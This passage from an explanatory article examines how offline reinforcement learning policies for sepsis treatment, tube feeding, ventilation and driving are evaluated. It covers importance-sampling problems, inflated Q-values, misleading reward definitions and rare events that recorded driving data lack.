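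$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over the steps of the stay. The weighted average of the patients' rewards estimates the new policy's value. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

A learned policy usually recommends a single treatment in each state, so one disagreement with the doctors gives a patient a weight of zero. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, a 4-step stay matches throughout once in 16 times and a 13-step stay once in 8,192. Gottesman and colleagues measured the loss on 3,855 test patients, using 750 states:

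| Policy | Patients with non-zero weight | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common treatment in each state | 167 | 6 |

With 25 patients and a mortality of 21%, the standard error of the death rate is about 8 percentage points, even if all the weights are equal. The 25 are also unusual patients, with very short stays compared with the average of 13 steps in the whole dataset.

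This selection can make a terrible policy look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never giving either drug seemed to beat every other policy, because its score counts only patients healthy enough to need neither. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a zero-drug policy also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 runs.

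Jeter and colleagues then built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour steps. It had a high estimated value, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They suggest that the algorithm can raise its score by recommending different treatments from those doctors gave in the hardest cases, because the evaluation then ignores those cases.

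Komorowski and colleagues replied that the re-analysis used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient proves little. They agreed that importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That answers the criticism that it avoids treatment, but the shortage of matching patients affects any policy that differs much from the doctors' in either direction.

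For evaluation, the 2018 study softened the policy to give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24, so no patient has a weight of zero. But if doctors give two treatments equally often, a single disagreement with the policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, so a few patients can still dominate the estimate.

The AI Clinician's final score is doubtful. The researchers built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients, which favours models that scored well by chance. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, which removes this bias. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues convert a value $V$ into a mortality rate $m$ with the approximation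 $V \approx \gamma^{T}(100 - 200m)$, where $T$ is the average number of steps. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and stays of 14 steps, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the recorded 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's to about 1.4%. Better dosing of two drugs is very unlikely to prevent more than nine deaths in ten. The AI Clinician's score was estimated only from its policy and the patients' outcomes, not the learned Q-values, so evaluation error is a better explanation than an overfitted Q-function.

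Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated their learned policy with a table of transition frequencies counted from the training patients. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 13 steps, a value of about 50 means that nobody dies, but the learned policy's value came out at about 70. Maximisation bias would produce this inflation, since the same table was used to choose the treatments and to score them. The inflated value is the closest these studies come to direct evidence of an overfitted Q-function. Confounding could also inflate the value, since the policy can choose at each step whatever treatment the healthier patients received. Refitting on half the patients would help separate the two causes, because inflation from noise should grow while inflation from confounding should stay about the same.

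Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million trajectories from their transition table under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. A table of frequencies almost automatically reproduces the average outcome of the records it was built from, because simulated patients move between states in the recorded proportions. The match therefore provides little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom chose.

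Unreliable scores also make it hard to choose between trained models. Lu and colleagues ran each setting five times and normally kept the run with the best off-policy estimate. Computing that estimate was not feasible for long-term rewards, so they chose a run by its Q-value instead, which risks selecting the network that overestimates most. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a guide for healthcare researchers, recommends that they report how they selected their models so that others can reproduce and compare the results.

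### Nutrition, ventilation and sepsis since 2025

Newer studies do more to account for actions missing from the data, but most still rely on past records for validation. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for tube feeding on more than 11,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. Every four hours, the policy sets targets for calories, protein and water. Each has four levels, which makes 64 combinations, but only 51 occur in the data, and the policy can choose only among those. They trained the Q-network with CQL. The policy earns a large reward for survival and small ones for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium within target ranges, so the intermediate transitions also carry some information.

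Tan and colleagues estimate a mortality of 18.8% under their policy, compared with 22.8% under the doctors. They obtained the 18.8% figure by relating estimated values to recorded deaths, so overestimating a value would directly lower the predicted mortality. They also found that patients whose feeding departed further from the policy were more likely to die, but found no such pattern for departures from a random policy.

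Gottesman and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison. In their sepsis data, mortality rose with distance from the learned dose, but it also rose with distance from a policy of never treating anyone, because sicker patients receive higher doses. The random policy in the feeding study is a useful control, but a policy of always feeding the least would be harder to beat.

The same question applies to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which derives the reward from clinical notes. Departing from its policy was associated with higher mortality about as strongly as departing from policies trained on survival or severity scores, and the new policy had stronger associations with measures of recovery. The ranking of the policies held on more than one dataset. But patients whose treatment departed from the policy also received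 considerably more vasopressor and fluid, as one would expect if they were sicker to begin with.

Ventilation has an even larger set of actions. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) consider six ventilator settings with 26,880 possible combinations and remove all but the 1,870 that occur in their data. They allow the same combinations for every patient, so a combination that doctors used on one kind of patient remains available for every other kind.

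To learn from so few examples of each combination, they write the Q-value as a sum with one term per setting. Every patient with a given oxygen level then helps estimate the term for that level, whatever the other settings were. This reduces variance but introduces bias wherever the effect of one setting depends on another. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) applies a related decomposition to MIMIC-III sepsis data and evaluates policies using weighted importance sampling and the effective sample size, which Gottesman and colleagues urge researchers to examine.

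Yousuf and colleagues also replace survival with ventilator-free days, the number of days within about a month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. With a 28-day limit, a survivor who comes off the ventilator permanently after 8 days scores 20, a patient who comes off after 8 days and dies on day 15 scores 7, and one who dies on the ventilator scores 0. This outcome distinguishes between survivors, so each patient contributes more information.

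Even with unlimited data, a policy can learn the wrong behaviour from its reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trains policies in a simulated cancer clinic. If the simulator counts progression only when a tumour grows during treatment, withholding treatment whenever the rules permit gives 53.79 progression-free months, the same as all three policies learned under that definition. AT50, an existing schedule that alternates treatment and breaks, gives 52.60. Growth during a break does not count as progression, so the reward does not favour treatment. Under the main definition, the learned policy reached 50.35 months and AT50 only 29.58, so the choice of definition alone determines whether the learned policy looks far better than AT50 or hardly different from it.

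Simulated patients let researchers measure a policy's results directly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to vary how often doctors can intervene and how far treatment adapts to the individual. Both factors changed the conclusions about the policies, and policies that treated patients better were not always safer.

### Rare events on the road

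A car can record its sensors and controls many times per second, so driving datasets rarely have too few transitions, but they can still miss rare events. Suppose a fleet stores ten transitions per second for 1,000 hours, or 36 million in all, and that a child runs into the road once every 10,000 hours on average (an invented rate). There is about a 90% chance that the recordings contain no such event.

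Even if the driving data contain one dangerous event lasting five seconds, the Q-function could be wrong by 100 on all of the event's 50 transitions and raise the mean squared TD error by only 0.014. An error of 0.12 on every ordinary transition would raise it by the same amount. Validation on held-out driving has the same weakness, because most held-out hours contain no dangerous event. In terms of the finite-sample bounds, the dataset is large but its coverage is poor.

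The recordings also come from drivers who usually avoid accidents, so they almost never show what happens when a driver does not brake for a child, just as hospital data contain few untreated patients in shock. Any penalty for a collision needs 50 rounds of fitted Q-iteration to affect a decision five seconds earlier. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the 36 million transitions in a thousand hours of motorway driving add far less information than the same number of independent transitions would.

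Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *VLM-SAFE* that logged driving underrepresents unusual situations and that signals of danger are often sparse or missing. Their offline method uses a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text, to rate each recorded situation from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal) based on the camera image and the car's speed. A recording can therefore provide information about danger without containing a crash. For example, a stopped school bus with children crossing would receive a low rating even if the recorded driver stopped in good time.

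The next step is to train a simulator on the recordings to predict future observations, rewards and safety ratings. The driving policy then learns from trajectories the simulator generates. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward, but where the safety rating is low, the method weakens that push, while a separate penalty keeps the predicted cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

In simulation, the method was safer than the alternatives, balanced safety and driving performance better, and coped better when traffic density differed from training. These results support using ratings, but they do not show that the method handles events missing from the recordings. The ratings add knowledge from the vision-language model's training data, while the imagined trajectories come from a simulator that learned from the same recordings. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators can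 produce unrealistic trajectories, especially early in training, and that agents trained in simulation often fail in unfamiliar environments.

A hand-built driving simulator can fill the gap in coverage because it can simulate a child in the road as often as engineers need. However, its pedestrians move according to its programmers' assumptions, and its camera images differ from real ones. A team that mixes simulated and real transitions therefore has to weigh the simulator's bias against the gaps in the real data, as in the method of Chen and colleagues.

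### What each field can test

| | Sepsis treatment | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant failure | Noisy values in thin cells, mixed with confounding | Extrapolation to dangerous situations that the data lack |
| Tests before deployment | Estimates from past patients, and studies of how doctors respond to advice | Simulation, replay of recordings, and supervised driving |
| Sources of more data | Other hospitals, newer records and trials | More driving, staged events and simulators |

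Policies are easier to test in driving than in intensive care. To be 95% confident that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours without one. A hundred supervised cars driving continuously could cover that in under two weeks, although the result would hold only for the roads and weather in the test. A trial in intensive care has to wait for patients and follow them for weeks, and each patient receives only one course of treatment.

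Researchers can more quickly study how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tests how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. Whether doctors follow the advice matters for safety, but the study doesn't measure whether patients would benefit.

Extra data also help the two fields in different ways. A second hospital's records add patients to cells that have few, but the confounding remains if its doctors also give more drugs to sicker patients for unrecorded reasons. Simulated patients fitted to the same records add no new evidence about how real patients respond. A simulated road can contain a situation missing from the recordings, because engineers know a good deal about how cars move and stop without learning it from those recordings.

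Komorowski and colleagues accept that their system needs prospective trials and is far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. Lu and colleagues suggest starting smaller, by looking for recommendations that stay the same across many reasonable versions of the analysis. Clinicians could then judge whether those recommendations make medical sense, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods than a Q-function.
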